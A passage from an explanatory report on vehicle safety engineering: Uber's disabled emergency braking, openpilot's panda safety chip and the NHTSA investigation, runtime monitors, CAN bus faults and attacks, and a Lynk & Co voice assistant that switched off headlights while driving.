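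These remain allegations. The Connexion's *French driving updates* (2026) reports that France's vehicle market surveillance authority and transport ministry are investigating whether software, sensors or the way they are combined could be responsible, and that manufacturers dispute claims of a widespread defect. An official form, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks drivers who report unwanted braking which assistance systems their car has. Establishing what happened may be difficult. A Cupra owner told The Connexion that the car had made two emergency stops on a motorway, but that its systems contained no record of a fault or event.

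The French cases involve the same kind of production system that Uber disabled. If the allegations are correct, leaving City Safety on would also have risked false braking. The allegations suggest why carmakers can't make emergency braking as sensitive as possible, even when a driver is there to override it.

### The NTSB's objection and Uber's changes

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, since a system under development will make errors. It objected to combining the suppression with not braking hard when a collision was unavoidable. The risk of a false alarm is a much weaker reason to hold back at that point, because the software has already spent a second checking and the hazard is still there.

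The agency also objected that Uber had switched off City Safety "without replacing their full capabilities", where "their" refers to Volvo's warning and braking functions. Uber's own system braked at no more than 0.71 g, and only if that would prevent the crash, so in some respects it offered less protection than the one it replaced. How much this matters depends on the other safeguards, and Uber had also removed the second operator. A day after the agency adopted the report, its chairman repeated the finding to the US Senate and said he was concerned about the safety culture of other companies doing similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019, in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

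Running both brake systems without a priority rule could also have been dangerous, but Uber could have solved the compatibility problems before testing at 45 mph, or kept two people in each car until it had. It did both after the crash. By the time it resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to set which system gets priority, depending on the circumstances, when both request emergency braking. City Safety then stayed on while Uber's system drove.

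Uber also shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the September 2018 version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, early enough to avoid her without needing emergency braking.

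Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so fewer situations become emergencies, and a needless stop is less likely to cause a serious rear-end collision. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same software could have worked without the suppression at the speed Uber had been driving in Tempe.

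## openpilot's separate safety chip

Uber switched off Volvo's braking system so that only one computer could command the brakes. openpilot, the open-source driver assistance software from section 4, has two computers in the command path. One runs the AI that drives the car. The other, a small microcontroller called panda, sits between the AI computer and the car's network and blocks any command that breaks a fixed set of rules. panda can block a violent steering command, but it can't brake for a stationary car that the AI has missed. NHTSA is investigating five crashes in which cars with openpilot devices hit stopped or slow vehicles, but it has not yet established the cause of any of them.

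The company behind openpilot, comma.ai, sells a $999 device with cameras and a computer, which owners mount on the windscreen and plug into the car's wiring. It works with more than 350 models from 27 carmakers, according to TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. openpilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times.

### How panda controls access to the car

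When panda powers on, it starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car. Under its published code, openpilot must select the safety rules for that model of car before panda will send any messages. These rules include a list of the messages openpilot may send, and panda blocks all others.

Steering and speed requests also need a second permission. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai blog post written for an earlier device, describes a variable in panda called "controls allowed". It turns on when the driver switches on cruise control and off when the driver cancels cruise control. Pressing the brake pedal must always turn it off immediately. In the standard software, pressing the accelerator also turns it off, although a setting lets the driver accelerate without disengaging openpilot. The current documentation, *Safety*, names only the brake pedal and the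 cancel button as ways to retake control.

panda applies these rules without help from the AI computer. If the AI computer keeps requesting a left turn after the driver has braked, panda blocks the requests. In Barr's account of the Toyota Camry, by contrast, the fail-safes ran inside the task they were meant to protect.

The next rule limits how strongly and how suddenly openpilot can act. According to *Safety*, the limits follow two ISO standards, and in steering they mean that the strongest permitted command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, that corresponds to

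a = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

This limit is slightly lower than the 3 m/s² in section 2's steering example, so a car in the middle of the same lane would reach the line after about 0.85 seconds instead of 0.77. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would move about 2.8 metres sideways and end up entirely in the next lane. The limit therefore protects a driver who is watching the road and can grab the wheel quickly, but it does much less for one who is slow to react.

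panda also expects a heartbeat, a regular signal that the AI computer is still running. If the signal stops for a few seconds, panda returns to silent mode. This is a timeout watchdog, with the weaknesses described in section 2.

panda's own failures are less dangerous than those of many monitors. If it loses power, it sends nothing, which has the same effect as blocking every command. An error in its rules would be worse, because every car of that model with the same software would have the error too.

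### One steering request through the checks

Suppose openpilot is steering a car along a straight motorway. It sends 100 steering requests a second, each for between 0 and 100 units of force to the left, and a request may exceed the previous one by at most 1 unit. These numbers are invented because the real limits differ between cars. The last request was for 20 units, and a memory fault changes the next one to 90.

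panda has already left silent mode, and steering requests are on the list for this car. Cruise control is on and the driver isn't braking, so "controls allowed" is on. The request is also below the maximum of 100. But it is 70 units higher than the last one, so panda blocks the message. If the computer keeps sending 90, panda keeps blocking it, and the driver has to steer.

Suppose the hardware is sound, but the AI mistakes a repair line in the tarmac for the edge of its lane. It requests 21 units, then 22, then 23, and reaches 90 after 0.7 seconds. Every request passes all of panda's checks. A corrupted network weight, as described in section 4, could produce the same smooth sequence, so whether panda blocks an error depends less on its cause than on how the requested values change over time.

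The car's own steering ECU is a further barrier. comma.ai uses only the messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, and cars have built-in protections for these. However, the steering ECU has no more information about the lane than panda does. comma.ai added panda's limits after injection testing, in which engineers send a car abnormal commands to see how it reacts.

| Error | Does panda stop it? |
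|---|---|
| The AI computer freezes | Yes, it returns to silent mode after a few seconds |
| A steering request continues after the driver brakes | Yes, immediately |
| The steering request jumps suddenly or exceeds the maximum | Yes |
| The car steers smoothly towards the wrong lane | No, if each request is within the limits |
| The car brakes for a phantom lorry | Only braking beyond the limit |
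| The AI doesn't brake for a stationary car | No, because there is no command to block |
| The driver falls asleep | No, driver monitoring runs on the AI computer |

### "Doing nothing is always a safe option"

comma.ai's case for this design is that, in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver may rely on the car not to jerk the wheel, but must never rely on it to take an action. On this view, a missed stationary car is a situation that the driver was always supposed to handle. *Safety* calls openpilot a "failsafe passive system" and compares it with other adaptive cruise control and lane centering systems.

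This separation is practical because panda's rules are short and don't depend on how the neural network works, so comma.ai can test them thoroughly and replace the driving model without rewriting them. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* goes further and claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or on anything else running on the main computer. It invites users to change the models, controls and sensors as long as they leave panda's code and the driver monitoring alone.

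That claim is too strong, because the post's first safety principle is that the driver must always pay attention, and the software that checks this runs on the main AI computer. If the software fails to detect a sleeping driver, panda will keep passing on requests within the limits. openpilot therefore has independent hardware protection against excessive commands, but its protection against missing commands depends on the driver and on that computer's monitoring.

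Users can also install forks, modified versions of openpilot by other developers. comma.ai forbids forks from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive commands. A fork that changes the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them. comma.ai can block developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers, but the software can still drive a car. A fork can also obey every rule and still use a driving model that is worse at recognizing stationary vehicles.

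### NHTSA investigation PE26007

NHTSA opened the investigation on 21 September 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations, the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. Two of the five crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) gives 14 injuries because it includes the deaths.

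NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Carscoops reports that the system was powered on or engaged in all five crashes, but Lambert quotes NHTSA as confirming this only for "multiple crashes". Even if the device was powered on, it may not have been controlling the car.

Details of three crashes appear in 杜咏芳 (2026), *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, a Chinese trade analysis:

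| Place and date | Car | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | 2020 Honda Accord | Hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries; the driver had reportedly set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Hit an emergency vehicle that had stopped on a highway |
| Utah, July 2026 | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Hit a stationary car at about 56 mph |

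The Louisiana crash appears to match one that state police had already described. According to *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, police said the RAV4 struck an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died. Lambert found four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data, and of those, only the Louisiana crash was fatal. The other fatal crash is presumably the fifth, whose report was missing from that data.

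It is unclear which software most of the cars were running. 杜咏芳 gives no openpilot version number for any of the crashes. comma.ai reported that the device in the Louisiana crash appeared to be running third-party software, which IT之家 identifies as a fork called FrogPilot. According to *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026), NHTSA wants to know whether drivers were using forks. If FrogPilot was running, investigators still have to establish whether any error came from the fork's changes or from code it shares with openpilot.

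comma.ai had not responded to TechCrunch's request for comment by the time of IT之家's summary on 27 September. Its website already warned that vehicles standing still in the same lane can affect the performance of openpilot's cruise control. NHTSA quotes other parts of the company's marketing, including a promise that the software can drive "for hours without intervention". As in the Uber crash, long periods without a problem may have made drivers less watchful, although nobody has shown that this caused any of the five crashes.

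### Who was responsible for the missing braking?

Panda could have worked as designed in these crashes if the AI didn't recognize the vehicle ahead and requested no braking. NHTSA's early description concerns detection and response, which would suggest a wrong AI judgment or a design limit rather than a hardware fault. A preliminary evaluation gathers evidence about a possible defect. It can end without a finding or lead to a deeper investigation and a recall.

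openpilot may not even have been in charge of the brakes. As 杜咏芳 explains, it controls both steering and speed in some cars, but in others it only keeps the car in its lane while the factory cruise control handles braking. A collision with a stationary car could then involve openpilot's software, the carmaker's, or both. Investigators need to know which system controlled the speed in each car before they can tell which one should have braked.

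When openpilot controls a car's speed, its own limits can restrict the response to a real emergency. comma.ai acknowledges that openpilot can produce only limited deceleration when sudden braking is necessary. Assume for illustration that the limit is 3.5 m/s², against 8 m/s² for full braking on a dry road. The stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so a car travelling at 56 mph (25 m/s) needs about 90 metres within the limit and 39 metres with full braking. If the AI detects a stationary car 60 metres ahead, braking within the limit can't prevent a collision that full braking could.

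The same limit makes a false alarm much less dangerous. In section 1's phantom lorry example, the car would lose 19 km/h instead of 43 before the driver regained control. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it restricted its emergency braking.

If the driver in the Missouri crash was asleep, openpilot's driver monitoring should have noticed, provided that it was running. openpilot would then have needed a way to make the car safe. It could slow the car down if it controls the speed, but if it controls only the steering, it can sound a warning or disengage. Disengaging while the driver is asleep leaves a fast car with nobody steering it, and 杜咏芳 points out that suddenly ending steering assistance at high speed may not be the safest choice.

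### Wrong actions and missing actions

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) ties this distinction to the level of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, any reaction the system makes must be correct. From Level 3 up, the system must also react whenever a situation requires it. Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, and the second liveness, meaning that the necessary thing happens. panda enforces some safety requirements but no liveness requirements.

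Engineers often call a design like panda's a doer/checker pattern. The doer is a complex program that produces commands, and the checker is a simpler one that can reject them. If the checker can only reject commands, someone must act after a rejection, and in openpilot that is the driver.

The Simplex architecture backs up a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify more thoroughly. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simpler controller when the system gets close to an unsafe state. In a variant called Certified Control, the main controller must send the monitor evidence that each action is safe, and the monitor can block the action or substitute a safer one.

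For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the decision module could hand over control when

d ≤ v × t + v² / 2a,

where d is the distance to the vehicle and t is the time the brakes need to respond. At 56 mph, with a response time of 0.2 seconds and full braking at 8 m/s², the switch would happen at about 44 metres. The simpler controller would then brake even though the AI had never requested it, which panda cannot do.

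The decision module needs a reliable value for d. If it gets d from the AI's list of objects, as the guard in section 1 does, it never switches for a vehicle the AI has missed. Simplex lets the car act when a command is missing, but the car still needs an independent way to detect that. It also needs a controller that is allowed to brake hard, which brings back the danger of false alarms.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

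The *Connected Dependability Cage* from section 1 is meant to provide the independent check by monitoring perception itself. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe an earlier version that used lidar to look for obstacles in a "safe zone" around the vehicle, which grows with its speed. They tested it on a track by driving a delivery vehicle towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After they adjusted the system, the vehicle stopped at least 1 metre before the obstacle.

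The lidar also produced stray points that could trigger needless stops. After the team filtered these out, the vehicle completed several laps without a false stop. The result is useful for a slow delivery vehicle, but even the top test speed is less than a quarter of the speed in the Utah crash. Braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so at that speed the detector would have to find obstacles much further away, where lidar returns fewer points from each one.

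In the 2026 version, the Function Monitor compares the objects that different AI models detect inside the safe zone, using thresholds from a hazard analysis. If the Anomaly Monitor finds a scene unlike those in the training data, the design calls for a switch to a simpler, non-AI perception system that recognizes objects in lidar data by size and shape.

The team tested a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with cameras and lidar in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first scenario, they placed a box showing a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, but the lidar model did not classify the box as a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the Function Monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

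With only two models, no majority could show which was right, so the vehicle stopped without resolving the conflict. Stopping was sensible in a car park with a real box in the way, but stopping for a harmless disagreement on a motorway would be phantom braking. The method could help when a camera model misses a stationary car that a lidar model detects. The comma four relies only on cameras, so it would need another sensor to make this comparison.

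In the second scenario, a person lay on the ground in front of the vehicle. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar, and the vehicle made an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception model on data from that encounter. On the second approach, the model recognized the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. This result shows that the model had learned the recorded scene, but not that it would recognize other people lying on other roads. Because the monitor no longer raises an alarm in this scene, the normal driving software has to stop the vehicle.

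*Connected Dependability Cage* mentions extensive vehicle testing in its summary but describes only these two staged scenarios in its evaluation, which it calls qualitative. The team tested each monitor separately and did not validate the automatic switch to the simpler perception system. They give no false-alarm rate and plan quantitative tests on public roads.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters because a monitor makes so many decisions. If it checked the scene 10 times a second and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a car would make a needless emergency stop about once every 28 hours of driving. If 30,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would make more than 1,000 such stops a day.

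## CAN bus faults that block a stop message

A monitor that detects a stationary car that the AI missed still has to get its stop request to the brake ECU. In many cars that request travels over the CAN bus, and a fault in any ECU on that bus can delay or block it. The fault often starts in the hardware, such as a damaged wire or a broken ECU. How dangerous it becomes depends on how the designers programmed each receiver to respond when messages stop arriving.

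### How two ECUs share one pair of wires

Bosch released CAN in 1986 to reduce the wiring between ECUs. Each message starts with an identifier, a binary number that indicates its content and priority. The lowest number has the highest priority, so no central computer has to decide which ECU may transmit. Real identifiers have 11 or 29 bits, according to *Classical Controller Area Network (CAN)* by the industry association CAN in Automation, but four bits are enough to show the rule.

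Suppose a monitor sends a stop request with identifier 0011 at the same moment as a door ECU sends a window status with identifier 0101. Each ECU sends its bits one at a time and reads back what the wires carry. When one sends 0 and the other sends 1, the wires carry 0.

| Bit | Stop request | Window status | On the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, so the door ECU stops sending |
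| 3 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 1 |

The wires have carried 0011 throughout, so the stop request continues undamaged, which is why Texas Instruments calls this arbitration "nondestructive." The door ECU tries again after the stop request has finished.

An ECU can't interrupt a message that is already being sent, so even an urgent request may have to wait for that message to end. At 500,000 bits per second, a common speed in cars, a full message takes about a quarter of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the timing budget in section 2.

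### An ECU that keeps transmitting

A software or hardware fault can make an ECU send messages without a pause, which engineers call a "babbling idiot" fault. If the door ECU repeats its window status this way, the stop request still wins the next round of arbitration because it has higher priority, and it arrives a fraction of a millisecond late. But if the faulty ECU repeats a message with the identifier 0001, which has higher priority than the stop request, the stop request loses every round and never reaches the brakes.

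CAN in Automation describes a deliberate version of this fault, in which malicious software makes an ECU send the highest-priority message so often that no lower-priority message gets through. The association still considers arbitration "a useful feature" and not a weakness, and wants carmakers to secure every external connection to the ECUs. That is sensible protection against attackers, but not against an ECU that breaks by itself.

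CAN's built-in fault handling doesn't help much here either. The repeated messages are correctly formed, so the other ECUs have no error to report, and it is normal for the monitor to lose a round of arbitration.

### Error counters and bus-off

CAN fault handling is meant for damaged messages. Every message includes a checksum, and the sender compares each bit it sends with what the wires carry. If any ECU detects an error, it signals the others to discard the message, and the sender tries again.

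Each ECU also keeps a count of its transmission errors. A failed transmission adds 8, and successful ones lower the count. Microchip's *Error Handling* gives two thresholds. Above 127, the ECU becomes "error passive", which means it must wait longer between messages and its error signals can no longer interrupt other ECUs. Above 255, it enters the "bus-off" state and stops transmitting. A count that starts at zero reaches 256 after 32 failures in a row (32 × 8). Because the ECU retries immediately, a bad connection could stop it from transmitting within about 10 milliseconds.

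Without this rule, one broken ECU could ruin every message on the network. But the transmitting ECU's error count rises by 8 even if the cause lies elsewhere, so a corroded connector can stop a working brake ECU from transmitting. An ECU in bus-off can't read messages either, according to *Disassembling the Design* (2022) by VicOne, a car-security subsidiary of Trend Micro. A brake ECU in this state would miss a stop request even if the request crossed the network intact.

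The ECU can rejoin the network after a reset, or after it has counted 128 quiet periods of 11 bits each. If the connector is still corroded, the ECU will soon drop out again. Designers have to choose between letting a possibly broken ECU back onto the network and keeping a needed one off it.

### The 2017 study

An attacker can also trigger this isolation on purpose. Palanca, Evenchick and colleagues (2017), in *A Stealth, Selective, Link-layer Denial-of-Service Attack Against Automotive Networks*, found that weaknesses in CAN's error handling could let an attacker disable a chosen ECU without sending a complete message. Security software that inspects only complete messages would miss the attack. The researchers traced the weaknesses to the CAN standard itself, so every manufacturer is affected.

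The test vehicle was an unmodified Alfa Romeo Giulietta. SecurityWeek reports that it was a 2012 model and that the demonstration disabled its parking sensors. The paper lists power steering and stability control as possible targets, but the test doesn't show how a moving car would behave without those systems.

ICS-CERT's *CAN Bus Standard Vulnerability*, an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, says an attack on a car requires physical access. Its only recommendation was to restrict access to ports, especially the diagnostic port. Palanca and colleagues also considered attackers who remotely compromise a part already in the car. Later research supports them. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, reports that attackers can remotely gain the necessary control over many ordinary ECUs. Restricting physical access therefore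 protects a car less than the alert suggested.

### What a receiver does when messages stop

A receiver can't distinguish a blocked message from a silent sender, because nothing arrives in either case. It can only detect that an expected message is late. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Communication* (2025), part of a software standard shared by carmakers and suppliers, gives engineers three options after a timeout. The software can return to an initial value, switch to a chosen substitute or keep the last value it received. By default, it keeps the last value. If the engineers set no timeout, the software doesn't monitor the message.

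Keeping the last value led Fiat Chrysler to recall 4.8 million vehicles in 2018. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-332* (2018) describes an electrical short that could stop all communication on one CAN bus while the cruise control was asking for more torque. The engine computer could then hold that request, so the car would maintain its speed or accelerate and the driver could not cancel the cruise control. Although the short would be a hardware fault, the computer's response to it was a software design choice. Dodge Journeys built before the 2014 model year handled the fault differently and were not included in the recall.

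Engineers found the problem in October 2017 while testing under a recently upgraded procedure. FCA US (2018) identified one possible case on the road, in a rented Dodge Journey. Investigators found dead rodents and damaged wiring in the car, but damage to those wires could not have stopped the CAN bus. Some ECUs had stored fault codes consistent with the driver's complaint, but the cause remained unknown. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Its remedy was new software that clears any active torque request when the bus stops. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 18V-332* (2020) shows that about three-quarters of the vehicles had received the remedy by the end of 2019.

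Clearing the request is right for engine torque, but the same rule could be dangerous for braking or steering:

| Last command before the messages stop | If the receiver holds it | If the receiver drops it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| More torque, to reach a set speed | The car keeps accelerating | The car coasts |
| Full braking for a real queue | The car keeps braking | The brakes release; one second into a stop from 100 km/h, the car is still doing about 71 km/h |
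| Full braking for a phantom lorry | The car stops on the motorway | The false braking ends |
| Steering through a bend | The car turns too far once the road straightens | The car runs straight on, out of the bend |

In the bend from section 2, going straight takes the car over the lane line in about 0.77 seconds, and holding the steering angle after the bend ends takes it over the opposite line just as quickly. In *To Zero or to Hold Control Inputs With Lossy Links?*, Schenato (2009) compared the two strategies mathematically and found that neither is always better, even for very simple systems.

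A receiver can hold the last command briefly and then move to a safe state. By the formula in section 2, holding a wrong steering command for 50 milliseconds would move the car only about 4 millimetres sideways. A brief hold therefore covers a few lost messages at little risk, but designers still have to decide what the safe state is for a longer silence.

When a stop request is blocked, holding the last received value is the wrong choice, because that value predates the request. Designers can instead reverse the logic, so that the monitor regularly sends permission to continue and the receiver starts a safe stop when the permission stops arriving. A babbling ECU would then cause a stop instead of preventing one. The drawback is that any network fault lasting longer than the timeout also stops the car, possibly in the fast lane.

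### Checking a message is easier than delivering it

Most research on CAN security is about whether a message is genuine. Of the 107 defence papers in Serag and colleagues' review, 88 mainly address message integrity and only five mainly address availability, which includes whether messages get through.

A message counter, which increases by one with each message, lets the receiver detect lost or repeated messages. The counter also exposes a frozen program that keeps sending an old command, which AUTOSAR's basic timeout would miss because it doesn't check the content of messages. But neither a counter nor CAN's checksum can recover a missing stop request, and a faulty computer can attach a correct counter and checksum to a wrong command.

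Authentication adds a code to each message, which the sender calculates with a secret key. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) uses this code to verify that data is recent and comes from the right ECU. Space is limited because a classical CAN message carries at most 64 bits of data, and AUTOSAR suggests using 24 of them for the code. Serag and colleagues consider shared keys the more basic problem. A compromised ECU can impersonate any other ECU that has the same key.

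Even perfect authentication proves only where a message came from, so a stop request with identifier 0011 and a valid code still always loses arbitration to a message with identifier 0001. Authentication can also cause messages to be lost, because it often uses counters to reject old ones. If the sender's and receiver's counters get out of step, the receiver may reject genuine messages until the counters match again. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a faster way to recover.

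Separating the networks limits how far a fault can spread. *Building Automotive Security on Internet Standards* (2025) describes a car divided into zones connected by an Ethernet backbone, and lists firewalls and the separation of data flows among the protections. If the babbling door ECU and the brakes are on different networks, the gateway between them can block the flood of messages. However, a stop request from an AI computer in another zone also depends on that gateway.

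A bus guardian is a separate circuit between an ECU and the network. *CAN Disabler* (2026) proposes one that allows an ECU to send only the messages on its list, and no more often than it should. This resembles panda's message filtering but adds a rate limit that would stop most babbling. A wrong command sent at the normal rate would still get through. Serag and colleagues find that guardians can counter most attacks but require expensive hardware changes. *CAN Disabler* focuses on ECUs with outside connections, which would require fewer guardians but leave the network exposed to faults in other ECUs, such as one that controls a door.

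Time-scheduled networks such as FlexRay give each ECU reserved time slots, so a correctly working ECU can't keep the others from transmitting. A broken one might still transmit outside its slots unless a bus guardian prevents it. Cost has also limited FlexRay's adoption. According to Palanca and colleagues, a CAN connection costs about half as much as a FlexRay one.

Serag and colleagues examined the written standards for two successors to CAN (CAN FD and CAN XL) and for 10BASE-T1S, a form of Ethernet in which several ECUs take turns on one pair of wires. They concluded that one ECU could probably still deny the others access on all three. CAN XL even allows an ECU to switch off its own error handling, in which case the bus-off rule can no longer isolate it. The team did not test these conclusions on working networks.

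A second path avoids the shared wires. In the Fiat Chrysler vehicles, the driver could still use the brakes or shift into neutral, as NHTSA's *Owners of Certain Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Should Stop Using Cruise Control* advised. The separate shut-off line in E-Gas doesn't have to win arbitration, although a connector or power supply shared with the network could still lead to a common-cause failure. The line can only cut power, so braking for a stationary car ahead would still need a second controller.

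## A voice assistant that switched off the headlights

On the night of 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric SUV, asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. The headlights went out too, and the car hit a motorway barrier. The company has confirmed that a voice command switched them off. Nothing blocked this wrong command, whereas in section 7 a correct stop request could not reach the brakes. The known causes are a misinterpreted sentence and software that let the assistant act on it. Nobody has shown that any hardware failed.

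### What the accounts agree on

The evidence is better than usual for such a crash. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that a dashcam video shows the collision and that Mu Jun, an executive in Lynk & Co's sales company, publicly acknowledged the incident. But the video can't show what the car's computers did, and press accounts differ on several details.

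One difference is the wording of the command. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) gives it as "turn off the reading light". A report of 1 March by Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese motoring news service, gives it as "turn off all reading lights", which the system took to mean all the vehicle's lights. The first version implies a larger error, because the software had to turn a request about one lamp into a request about all of them, whereas in the second it only had to drop the word "reading". Both versions are translations from Chinese.

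Most accounts say the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says a passenger triggered it by accident. The accounts also disagree about how the assistant responded to attempts to turn the lights back on. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the driver asked the assistant to turn the headlights on and it replied that the "operation could not be completed". Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that the assistant had not responded to repeated attempts to wake it. It also reported that nobody was injured.

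The manual controls are the least clear part. Owners of the brand told Gasgoo that if the lights go out by mistake, a driver can pull and hold the high-beam lever, then restart the system later. The lever gives light only while the driver holds it. Mu Jun's statement implies that the Z20 also has a manual way to switch the headlights, but this could be a menu on the touchscreen. It is unknown whether the driver tried either method or knew about the lever.

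### Four failures in one crash

The first failure was that the assistant misinterpreted a request about the reading lights as applying to the headlights as well. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that voice recognition may need another five to ten years or longer to mature, so designers have to assume that such errors will continue.

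The error was dangerous only because the assistant had permission to control the headlights. If it could have controlled only the cabin lights, the same misunderstanding would at worst have left a reading light on.

Permission can also depend on what the car is doing. Switching off the headlights by voice is harmless in a garage, so a designer might reasonably allow it there and forbid it on the road. Gasgoo describes a "safety gate" in some cars that checks the speed and whether it is dark before accepting such a command. Either the Z20 had no such check or this command got past it. A speed check uses the wheel sensors, so it still works when the assistant has misunderstood the driver.

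The last failure was in recovery. The driver tried to undo the assistant's mistake through the assistant, so one faulty component could both turn the headlights off and prevent the driver from turning them back on. A spoken request is also slower than a switch. If the request and its answer take four seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 110 metres before the driver learns that the request has failed, compared with 28 metres if the driver takes one second to reach a switch.

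If the InsideEVs account is right, the car accepted the dangerous command and, for unknown reasons, rejected the harmless one. Turning headlights on needs no permission check, since dipped headlights do almost no harm when they aren't needed.

### What is known about the electronics

Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) identifies the Z20's platform, Geely's Sustainable Experience Architecture, and its cabin software, Flyme Auto. Lynk & Co has not published the path from the assistant to the headlamps, or said whether the lighting ECU ran its own checks. Internet Info Agency blames a centralized architecture that failed to isolate permissions for safety-critical functions. This is plausible, but its report gives no source.

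The cause was probably software. Owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed the flaw long before the crash, and a random hardware fault would be unlikely to produce the same behaviour in many cars. The company also says it changed the behaviour with a remote update, which can't repair a broken part. The possible hardware-level problem is the one described in section 1, that the driver has no physical way to intervene. Whether the Z20 has this problem depends on its light controls.

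Zhang called the incident a problem of voice recognition and control logic rather than product quality, but faulty logic can make a product defective just as a faulty part can. Lei Wen, a lawyer interviewed by Gasgoo, said the owner could sue the manufacturer and the seller if the unwanted switch-off and the lack of a physical emergency control amount to a product defect. Clear instructions about the manual controls might reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a workaround that only experienced owners know would be a weak defence.

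### What the remote update fixed

Mu Jun announced the update on 26 February, the day after the crash. While the car is moving, the headlights can now be switched off only by hand.

| Failure | Effect of the announced rule |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | None; the assistant can still confuse two lamps, but the mistake no longer darkens a moving car |
| Permission | Removes the assistant's power to switch off the headlights while the car is moving; the rule doesn't mention other functions |
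| Missing speed check | Adds one, which works as long as the car has a correct speed reading |
| Recovery | None; if the headlights go out for another reason, the driver has the same ways to restore them as before |

The company called the update an "optimization" of voice control, so it may also have improved how the assistant interprets commands, but it explained only the rule. The rule is the more valuable change because it would have prevented this crash however badly the assistant misunderstood the command.

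The rule still leaves a gap when the car is stationary but not parked. The same misunderstanding could switch off the headlights while a driver waits in a queue on an unlit road, unless the software counts a car in Drive as moving. If Lynk & Co put the rule in the voice software, a command from a phone app or a later programming error could also bypass it.

Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, and some experts argued that it should have, according to the summary published with Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). A manufacturer can both recall cars and update them remotely, although industry insiders quoted by Global Times presented remote updates as a faster alternative to recalls. Fiat Chrysler's recall, described in section 7, also used new software as the remedy, and it produced a public description of the defect and a count of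 the repaired cars. Lynk & Co's announcement included neither a technical explanation nor a count.

### "Turn off all lights" in other cars

After the crash, owners of other Chinese cars tried similar commands, though these informal tests don't show how common the behaviour is. The evidence is strongest for Zeekr, another Geely brand. Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that Zeekr cars would switch off their headlights while moving when told to "turn off all lights", although Zeekr's customer service said the function normally worked only in Park. By 8 March, the agency had reported that Zeekr had changed how its software handles vague commands and was reviewing safety-related functions in all its models.

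The Deepal S05 reportedly carried out the same command, but the only evidence is the tests and a noncommittal reply from customer service. Tesla and Xiaomi cars required the driver to park first. *Voice Commands*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual, confirms that some spoken commands work only in Park, though its examples don't include headlights. XPeng cars allowed the command only through a shortcut the owner had set up.

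Ismail reports that most cars in these tests blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights, but some models did not block a vague request to turn off "all lights". A likely explanation is that the designers attached the check to the specific request. "Turn off all lights" is a different request, which the software expands into separate commands for the reading lights, the headlights and the rest. If the check runs only on the original request, it never examines the headlight command. A check at the headlamps would examine every headlight command, however the request was worded.

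### A switch and a rule in the lighting ECU

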